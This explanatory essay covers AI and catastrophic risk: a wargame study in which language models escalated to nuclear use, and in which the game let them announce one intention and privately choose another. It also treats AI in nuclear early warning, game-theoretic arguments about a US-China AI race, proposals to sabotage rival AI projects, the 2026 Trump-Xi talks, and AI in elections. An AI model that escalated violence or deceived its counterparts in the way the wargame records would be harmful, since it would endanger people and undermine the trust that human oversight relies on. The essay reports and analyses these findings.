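The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons and the other has a larger army. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, announces an intention and then privately picks an action, which may differ from the announced intention. Both sides move at once. They choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models see only descriptions of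 these actions, but the software gives each one a value between −95 and 1,000. The side with the higher value gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5% to 15% chance of an "accident" that pushes them one to three steps higher, and the opponent can't tell that it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached a value of 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The results for each model were:

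| Model | Games reaching 450 or more | Games reaching 850 or more (threats against cities) | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure is a share of games, not of moves. The models made about 650 moves in all, and Payne counts 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides' last moves in every game had also been that high, the total would be 70, or about 11% of moves.

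The definition is also loose. Two of the actions above 450 are worded as threats or preparations, so a side could reach the band without firing anything. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games either, the share with actual nuclear use would fall from 20 games in 21 to 17, or 81%, which would still be remarkably high. An accident could also push a lower choice above 450. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents of this kind, and only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one case.

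The game's rules partly explain this behavior. A side that concedes usually loses ground, and civilian deaths don't affect the score. Some scenarios come close to instructing players to use nuclear weapons. One tells both players that an enemy first strike is coming and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which Payne finds alarming, but a good player might not choose them in a game like this either.

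The rules can't explain why the models behaved so differently from each other, or why GPT-5.2 changed so much between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it crossed the 450 line 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the line every time and won 75% of its games. The deadline games also had more frightening scenarios, so, as Payne concedes, the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario.

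No people played Payne's game, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%. The nearest comparison is a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave national security experts and language models a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models were older than the ones in Payne's game, and the scenario was different. Real leaders have never used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but they risked losing their countries and their families, and experts in a wargame do not.

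Payne's study is useful mainly as a test of possible AI advisers. It provides almost no evidence about how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. In the first-strike scenario, Claude opened one game by pulling its forces back, citing significant gaps in the intelligence. In another, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn because the chance to strike first was "closing", although its opponent had already used nuclear weapons by then, so the two situations were not the same. Before asking a model for advice, a president's staff would want to know which of these responses it tends to give and whether mentioning a deadline changes that. They could test this in peacetime, but they would have to repeat the test with each new model, as the three Payne tested are already out of date.

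### Would leaders hand over the decision?

Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about technology and war, thinks research of this kind focuses on the wrong source of danger. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) presents his argument that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

Some of the reasons are technical. An enemy could try to manipulate the data that such a system receives, and there are no records of nuclear wars to train it on. There are also legal barriers, including an American defence law for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop. Armed forces also don't need AI for this job. Software helps them find moving targets, as it did in Iran, but planners choose most nuclear targets long in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed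 forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

The political reason is the most persuasive. People who fight their way to the top of a government rarely doubt their own judgement, and Singer can't imagine them giving up the most important decision of their lives. Voters would object too. Autocrats are even less willing to share power, and in China one man has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

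Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War, complicates Singer's prediction. By most accounts, which Horowitz summarises, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, and it used no AI. But it shows that leaders who fear dying before they can retaliate may accept automation that they would otherwise refuse. Horowitz expects this temptation to be strongest in states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan. Singer's prediction is therefore more likely to hold for the United States and China than for every nuclear power.

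### Three ways AI could still raise the danger

Singer's more worrying claim is that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. The first of three ways it could do so is through arms races. Earlier rivals could tolerate being behind. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, and China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Singer argues that leaders tend to see AI as a race with one winner, so each advance by a rival looks like a disaster.

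Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how AI could undermine confidence in that ability. If AI helps a rival to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, a government may start to fear that it will lose its weapons unless it uses them first. Horowitz doubts that the tracking will be good enough, since a launcher can move before a missile arrives and the ocean is very hard to monitor. But a government's doubt about whether its weapons would survive could be dangerous in a crisis, even if they are safe.

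The second route is miscalculation. Faked images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, but Singer worries more about leaders who misjudge the technology itself. Before 1914, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first. This belief hurried them into a war that those inventions then turned into a stalemate. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in bombers, and later in missiles. Military AI makes such mistakes easier because it can't be counted like bombers, and satellite photographs can't show how well a rival's software will work in battle. This seems the strongest of Singer's three routes, because it requires only that leaders repeat a kind of error they have made before.

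The third route is shorter decision time. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Boost-glide weapons, which separate from a rocket and then manoeuvre towards their target, could reduce this to under ten minutes. In 1979, it took six minutes for satellite data to cast doubt on the alarm, which would use up most of that time.

The danger of short warning is real, but it is doubtful how much AI adds to it. Singer says these weapons rely on AI to steer, yet engineers were working on manoeuvring warheads long before modern AI. Satellites can detect the rocket launch, and missiles fired from submarines near an enemy's coast have given very short warning for decades. AI may add to nuclear risk more clearly through its effect on conventional war. Horowitz suggests that if a country fears losing a fast conventional war before its leaders can think,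 it may adopt riskier nuclear procedures in advance, such as launching as soon as a warning arrives or letting local commanders decide whether to launch.

### Authority and belief

Singer adds that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That is probably true, but a leader's judgement depends on what the leader believes is happening, and a president cannot personally check a radar screen. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders could formally make the decision but in practice endorse machine outputs they can't understand or check. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also argues that AI's main effect is on how people think about escalation, though it treats this more as a change to understand than as an impending disaster.

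Experimental evidence supports part of this worry. Horowitz cites work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a highly reliable automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were not military commanders, and a nuclear alarm would get far more scrutiny than a laboratory task. But the air strike in Minab showed that trained officers can approve a target based on a record that has been wrong for years.

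The design of a warning system could make a false alarm harder to recognize. Petrov knew that the satellites and the radar disagreed. If software had merged both into a single estimate, such as 90% confidence in an attack, he might never have learned of the conflict. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that older rule-based programs give the same answer every time for reasons people can trace, whereas how neural networks find patterns is difficult to understand. An officer with only a few minutes to decide could not work out why such a system was so confident.

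A large government may also have several such systems. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often compete, and Erskine and Miller expect them to build separate AI tools. A president could then receive conflicting AI assessments during a crisis, which Erskine and Miller see as a further burden on the leader. Conflicting assessments could also be a safeguard, since they are a warning that one of the systems is wrong.

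The reply to Singer is sound in principle, but nobody has shown that it holds for a real government. Erskine and Miller call their expectations speculative, and no public evidence shows a leader relying on AI in a nuclear crisis. If it did happen, outsiders might not find out for decades, as with B-59.

The best-known diplomatic agreement on the subject is a joint political statement from November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has no inspections or penalties. Singer thinks it was easy to make because neither man would have considered anything else. It has some value as a public commitment by two rivals, which later leaders would find embarrassing to abandon. But it covers only who makes the decision, so a government could comply fully while its leader believed a false warning from an AI system.

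Since 2022, American policy has required a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and 61 states supported similar language at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warnings and intelligence. Neither text specifies how much the human has to understand. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls for more time to judge whether a warning is reliable. It also calls for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the US president can order a nuclear attack alone.

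### What AI could do for early warning

AI might also have made the false alarms of the Cold War less dangerous. Horowitz argues that software that recognises a launch faster would give leaders more time to think, and that it doesn't get tired or angry. It could compare satellite, radar and other data within seconds and detect inconsistencies between them. In that case AI would reduce the risk. Horowitz also worries that officers might for a time distrust good software and so miss its help in spotting a false warning.

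The obstacle is that designers would have to train the program on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from. This is a problem because a simulation can look exactly like a real attack, as the picture produced by a computer test did in the 1979 alarm. A program trained to recognise realistic attacks might also have mistaken that picture for a real attack, unless it also checked other sensors.

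A better system can also make each remaining alarm harder to doubt. In a hypothetical example, a country faces one real surprise attack and 100 false alarms over 1,000 years. An alarm then has about a 1% chance of being real, so officers have good reason to be sceptical. If AI removes 90 of the false alarms, that chance rises only to about 9%. Most alarms are still false, but they now come about once a century from a system with an excellent reputation.

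Suppose an old warning system gives one false alarm every 10 years and a more accurate AI system gives one every 100 years. If officials would wrongly act on 1% of the old system's false alarms and 10% of the new one's, each system would lead to an average of one mistaken launch every 1,000 years. The AI system would be more dangerous than the old one if officials acted on more than 10% of its false alarms, and safer if they acted on fewer. Nobody knows how often real officers would act on them, but armed forces could learn something by including false alarms in exercises and recording how often crews question them. They could also keep one sensor, perhaps a radar, entirely separate from the AI, so that an officer who doubts an alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, has something to check it against.

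## The United States, China and the race for advanced AI

The United States and China were rivals long before either had advanced AI. Their armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for the island. A trade war between the two countries began in 2018. When Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) still listed trade and Taiwan among the two countries' long-standing disputes.

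AI entered this rivalry gradually. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, largely to slow China's military modernisation. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, lists what the race depends on, including chip factories, the machines that print circuits onto chips, electricity, a few hundred elite engineers and data scientists, and up to $9 trillion of investment over five years. Many of the best chip factories are in Taiwan, so AI has also raised the stakes of the older dispute over the island.

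Politicians made these choices, and if AI stopped improving tomorrow, the two governments would still disagree about Taiwan. AI adds a new reason for fear, because each government may expect the other to become much stronger within a few years. Fears like this have led to wars before, and there is a fairly exact theory of how this happens.

### Why rivals fight when both could gain from a deal

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100 units in every period, such as control of a region's trade. If they fight, the winner keeps it for good. A has a 60% chance of winning, and the war would do lasting damage that leaves each side 10 units worse off per period. A can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 units per period from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives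 A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than war, which leaves the question of why they would ever fight.

One answer is hidden information. If A has secretly developed better military software, B may think that A's chance of winning is only 30%. B then expects 60 units from a war while A expects 50, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. A could tell B about the software, but a weaker A would have reason to make the same claim. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might also show B how to defend itself. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that states that use algorithms to process more information are more likely to spot windows of opportunity and risk. Processing more information might correct B's mistake, but it could also reveal a good moment to attack.

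The other answer is that nobody can force a state to keep its promises. This problem arises even when both sides know everything. Suppose both know that an AI advance will raise A's chance of winning from 60% to 90% next period. After the advance, A could expect 80 units per period from a war. It would never settle for less, so B could hope for 20 at most. B now faces this choice:

| | This period | Each later period |
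|---|---|---|
| B fights now | 30 | 30 |
| B waits, and A makes the best offers it ever would | 100 | 20 |

If B waits, it gains 70 units now but loses 10 in every later period. If B values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to 10*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 70 when *d* is above 0.875. Above that value, B prefers war now even if A concedes everything today. A would be willing to promise B 35 units per period forever, and B would rather accept that than fight. But B knows that A could take most of those units back after the advance.

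The result depends heavily on the numbers. With the best offers in the table, B can gain from attacking only if the rise in A's chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the rise is 30 points and the combined costs are 20 units. A rise to only 80% would not be enough to cause a war, and neither would a rise to 90% if war cost each side 15 units. But if A drove the hardest possible bargain after the advance, B would get nothing from then on, and it would prefer war at any value of *d* above 70%.

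The speed of the advance also matters. If a period lasts one year, many governments probably care enough about next year to pass the 87.5% mark. If it lasts ten years, B has to value each year at about 98.7% of the one before to pass it, because A has a decade in which to make concessions. War is also less attractive if its result doesn't last, for instance because A rebuilds its laboratories a few years after losing.

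The example also treats each state as a single person. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, this can make people underestimate how much leaders' interests may differ from their country's. A ruler who expects to lose power may benefit from a war even if the country loses it.

### Six routes from AI to war

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed six ways in which AI might contribute to a war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025):

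1. AI gives a state such a large military or economic advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
2. Leaders fear that a rival is about to gain such an advantage, and attack to prevent it.
3. AI lowers the human and material costs of war, so aggression looks cheaper.
4. AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to turn public anger against a foreign enemy.
5. An AI system takes a military action that nobody intended, which starts or worsens a crisis.
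6. AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice, and the leaders miscalculate.

The example illustrates the second route, and the third would make B's problem worse. If AI halved the cost of war to 5 units per side, B would prefer to fight whenever it valued each period at more than about 76% of the one before.

Burdette and colleagues still think that none of this is likely to trigger a major war directly. Their reasons are that leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, that nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and that institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures limit the risk further. These are good reasons, but most of them describe how people behaved before advanced AI. The last two routes would also weaken human oversight, so it can't fully count as a safeguard against them. The conclusion also leaves out slower, indirect effects, such as an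 arms race that makes both governments readier to fight over Taiwan. Even a small increase in the likelihood of a great-power war matters, because such a war would raise the chance of other catastrophes.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also concludes that war is unlikely. It considers three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. More surprisingly, it finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

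The same holds in the example with A and B. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a war now, but only a 60% chance once B catches up. A can expect 80 units per period from a war now and at most 70 from a deal later. Even if B concedes everything today, A gains only 20 units by waiting, because it could already take nearly everything by force, and it then loses 10 units in every later period. A therefore prefers war if it values each period at more than about 67% of the one before.

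No government has yet gone to war over a rival's AI, so the evidence consists of theory and comparisons with other technologies. The closest recent precedent is the war over Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Nuclear weapons, perception, ambiguity and speed

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors disagree with one another about what makes the race dangerous and how far nuclear weapons will keep the peace.

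Fearon argues that AI will not change the fact that nuclear powers can destroy each other's cities. To escape retaliation, a state would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons. For such a strike, the attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead and hit them all at about the same time. Nobody could rehearse this, so even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became too good, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country.

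Fearon's best illustration is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. An AI boom that made the United States several times richer would not change that. In the example, nuclear weapons make the losses from war far greater than the 40 units that B could hope to win, so B would rather end up with nothing than attack. They also make it very hard for A to turn better technology into a 90% chance of conquering B.

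This is a powerful argument against a preventive war between the two countries, but it protects Beijing and Washington better than it protects Taiwan. Fearon expects AI to be useful in fights over limited territory, and says that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more, but the bidding can also end in disaster. Taiwan is one of the disputes Fearon names where that risk is highest. (His greater worry about AI is that it will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.)

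Mueller's essay is about what leaders believe. If Chinese leaders became convinced that an American AI system would soon make their missiles useless, it would hardly matter that Fearon was right. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He therefore advises the American government not to oversell what AI can do for its armed forces, though he recognises that companies seeking investors have good reason to oversell it. China might also prefer to let American firms go first and then copy or steal their results, in which case an attack would be counterproductive.

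*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also from Perry World House, supports Fearon's view of what would happen on the battlefield. It argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories in major wars hard to achieve. It concludes that preventive war should be unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers agree with this assessment, so Mueller's point about beliefs still applies.

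Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when no one knows how far ahead a rival is. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period from 1945 to 1962, with repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps would therefore prefer fast development, as long as governments can follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and computing power in use. Once AGI arrives, it might help rivals predict how the other side would react to a blockade or sanctions.

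Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed is dangerous because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners. In 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testing of new models typically took days or weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before people can intervene.

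Brundage's argument is stronger than Kreps's. Kreps's case depends on transparency, but Kreps concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. A race makes that disadvantage harder to accept. Even complete transparency would solve only the problem of hidden information. In the example, A and B agree on every number, and B may still want to fight. This problem is worse when the advance is faster, because A has less time to make concessions.

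Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence for the race, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that built and kept control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, could dominate its rivals. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other governments would have reason to stop the project in either case, so any state that tried to gain a monopoly should expect sabotage. Saboteurs might start by secretly spoiling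 a model's training. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney describes the more drastic options as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on them or their power supplies.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, however, governments threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how this could work. Governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate. The main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. A government that saw a rival heading towards one would start with minor interference and escalate in steps, leaving time to negotiate. Neither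 side would protect its data centres in ways that looked like a drastic escalation, and inspections would eventually supplement spying.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival. In the example, if sabotage kept A's chance of winning from rising above 80%, and A then offered B a good enough deal, B would have no reason to start a war.

Critics doubt that governments could carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is easy to disrupt, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, security at most laboratories is poor, and chip supply depends on a few fragile links. That may be true now, but laboratories can improve their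 security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI down but not stop it for good.

A second objection is that AI development offers no clear threshold for sabotage. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so there would be no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one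 has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

The comparison with the power grid is limited because everyone notices a blackout. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory's AI systems are developing their successors with little human help or with none. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions to everyone else.

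The most serious worry is that MAIM would make war more likely. Mazarr predicts a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's laboratories with near paranoia and may misread what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja think a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway, and that agreed steps and regular talks would at least give it some structure.

Mazarr sees little sign so far that leaders think in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to wide use matters as much as having the best model. If Mazarr is right, a publicly declared policy of sabotage could create the fear it was meant to manage.

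Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI, and would put most of the effort into surviving attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only while data centres can be attacked. A government can pursue resilience without trusting its rival, but well-protected American data centres would not reassure Chinese leaders who were afraid of falling behind.

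### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

A reliable agreement would be better than threats, but governments would need to verify compliance. In another of the essays by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that this is difficult because military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would need to see the algorithms and data each side most wants to hide. Brundage is more hopeful. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could start by asking laboratories to account for their computing power.

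Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but these talks did not get nearly that far.

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Washington summit ended without a binding agreement on AI. Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". The two sides agreed to continue a dialogue and to discuss, but not yet to create, a way of notifying each other about AI incidents. This is less definite than CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* suggests. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

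The US and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not discuss a specific definition. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before they met.

The most specific claim came a day later, in a CNBC interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a longer quotation, which includes a second, narrower promise that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".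 A single drone strike might not count as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. China's account, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December 2026, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent said, but much vaguer, and it doesn't mention weapons. So far, the military promise rests on an American official's account of a conversation, whereas the 2024 commitment by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was in writing.

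The measures could still help. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company by accident, a working incident channel would let Beijing explain before Washington treated the break-in as an attack, although Washington would have to believe the explanation. Keeping people in charge of major military actions would make a flash war less likely. But neither measure limits how powerful each country's AI becomes, which is the source of the problem with promises in Fearon's theory. Even if A's commanders personally approved every strike, A's chance of winning would still rise from 60% to 90%.

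## Election misinformation from 2024 to the 2026 US midterms

An election can transfer power peacefully only if the losers accept the result. In 2024, countries with more than half the world's population held major elections, and many experts expected AI fakes to corrupt them. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk.

### How people used AI in the 2024 elections

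Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked this prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The 78 cases came from WIRED magazine's list of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. The researchers coded a case as deceptive if someone had used AI to make people believe something false, for example with a video of a candidate saying words the candidate never said. They coded parodies, openly translated speeches and chatbots' wrong answers to genuine questions as non-deceptive. For each deceptive case, they estimated what it would have cost to hire a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to make something similar without AI.

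Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. Of the rest, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were political deceptions. Many of the non-deceptive cases were ordinary campaigning. One candidate in California lost his voice to laryngitis, so he typed messages at meetings with voters and a cloned voice read them out. Each deceptive item would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One video on WIRED's list turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

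In the best-known American case, a phone call used a copy of President Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call played a fixed recording, so a human impersonator would have done just as well. "Cheap fakes", misleading media made without AI, were also far more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In a cheap fake from India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory.

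The weakest part of the study is WIRED's list, which could include only what somebody had noticed and recognised as AI. It would miss a fake that fooled everyone, as well as most AI-written comments on social media. The cost estimates also cover only one item at a time. A few hundred dollars is cheap for a video, but someone who wants 10,000 differently worded posts in five languages saves a great deal by using AI.

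Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing evidence from 2024 and older research on persuasion. They argue that false content can affect an election only if people see it and believe it, and that AI helps with neither. Voters have limited attention and mostly rely on a few sources they already trust. The people who consume the most misinformation seek it out because it fits their views, and they can already find more than enough of it online. More realistic fakes make little difference because people judge a video largely by who shares it, and they trust a blurry phone video on the BBC more than a perfect one from a stranger.

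Politicians need AI even less to mislead voters. Simon and Altay point out that a politician can use a true story about a crime by one immigrant to support a false claim about immigrants in general. The most damaging false claim in recent American elections was President Donald Trump's claim that fraud had cost him the 2020 election. In January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released, his supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress was certifying the result.

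Simon and Altay's argument applies best to countries with news organisations that many people trust and that use AI carefully. They accept that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates, but see no reason why it would be more effective there than other false content.

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, looking for uses of AI that lists of deepfakes miss. The interviewees included fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. AI mainly made people more efficient, by helping them translate messages, turn text into sound or video, and reword the same message many times so that neither readers nor automatic filters would recognise the copies.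 The interviews can't show whether any of this changed votes, but they suggest that much of AI's usefulness didn't depend on how realistic the fakes were.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

These findings cover 2024. By the November 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using AI-generated images and video in paid advertising on a large scale.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, has the best running count of AI-generated political ads. The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that they found the ads through news reports, searches for AI disclaimers and their own monitoring for AI images. They used a commercial estimate of what the sponsor spent on each ad. Their first figures appeared in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Greenwood (2026) reported their October count in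 *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Deck (2026) relayed a total that the journalism institute Poynter published after the election in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

| Cumulative count | Ads found | Spending | From Republican or allied sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% of ads | 48% of ads |
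| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads | 31% of ads |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million | over 80% of ads | under 30% of ads |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% of ads | not given |

The October figures for party and disclaimers come from Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). All the totals are probably too low, because no federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI and good AI images are hard to spot. The share of ads without a disclaimer may also be higher than the table shows, since ads with one were easier to find.

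Deck adds that the final total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. This implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, so almost any serious use would have produced a very large multiple. In May, AI ads made up only about 1% of all the advertising that the Wesleyan group had counted.

By October, the average sponsor had spent about $620,000 per ad. Nearly all of that must have gone toward showing the ads, because a short AI video costs very little to make. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's point about 2024 that AI makes content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. An advertiser with money can still buy distribution.

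Campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. In March, the Republicans' national Senate committee showed an AI-generated Talarico reading posts from his social media account. The fact-checking site PolitiFact confirmed that the posts were real but the footage was fake. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican group, then spent six figures on a campaign in which a fake Talarico wore a dress and sang a parody of a well-known show tune. In September, his opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an artificial Talarico delivered remarks about God, Christianity and biological sex. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) found that the ad was based on real remarks but changed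 some of the wording and removed some of the context. Other Republican ads placed Democratic candidates beside polarising figures such as Hillary Clinton.

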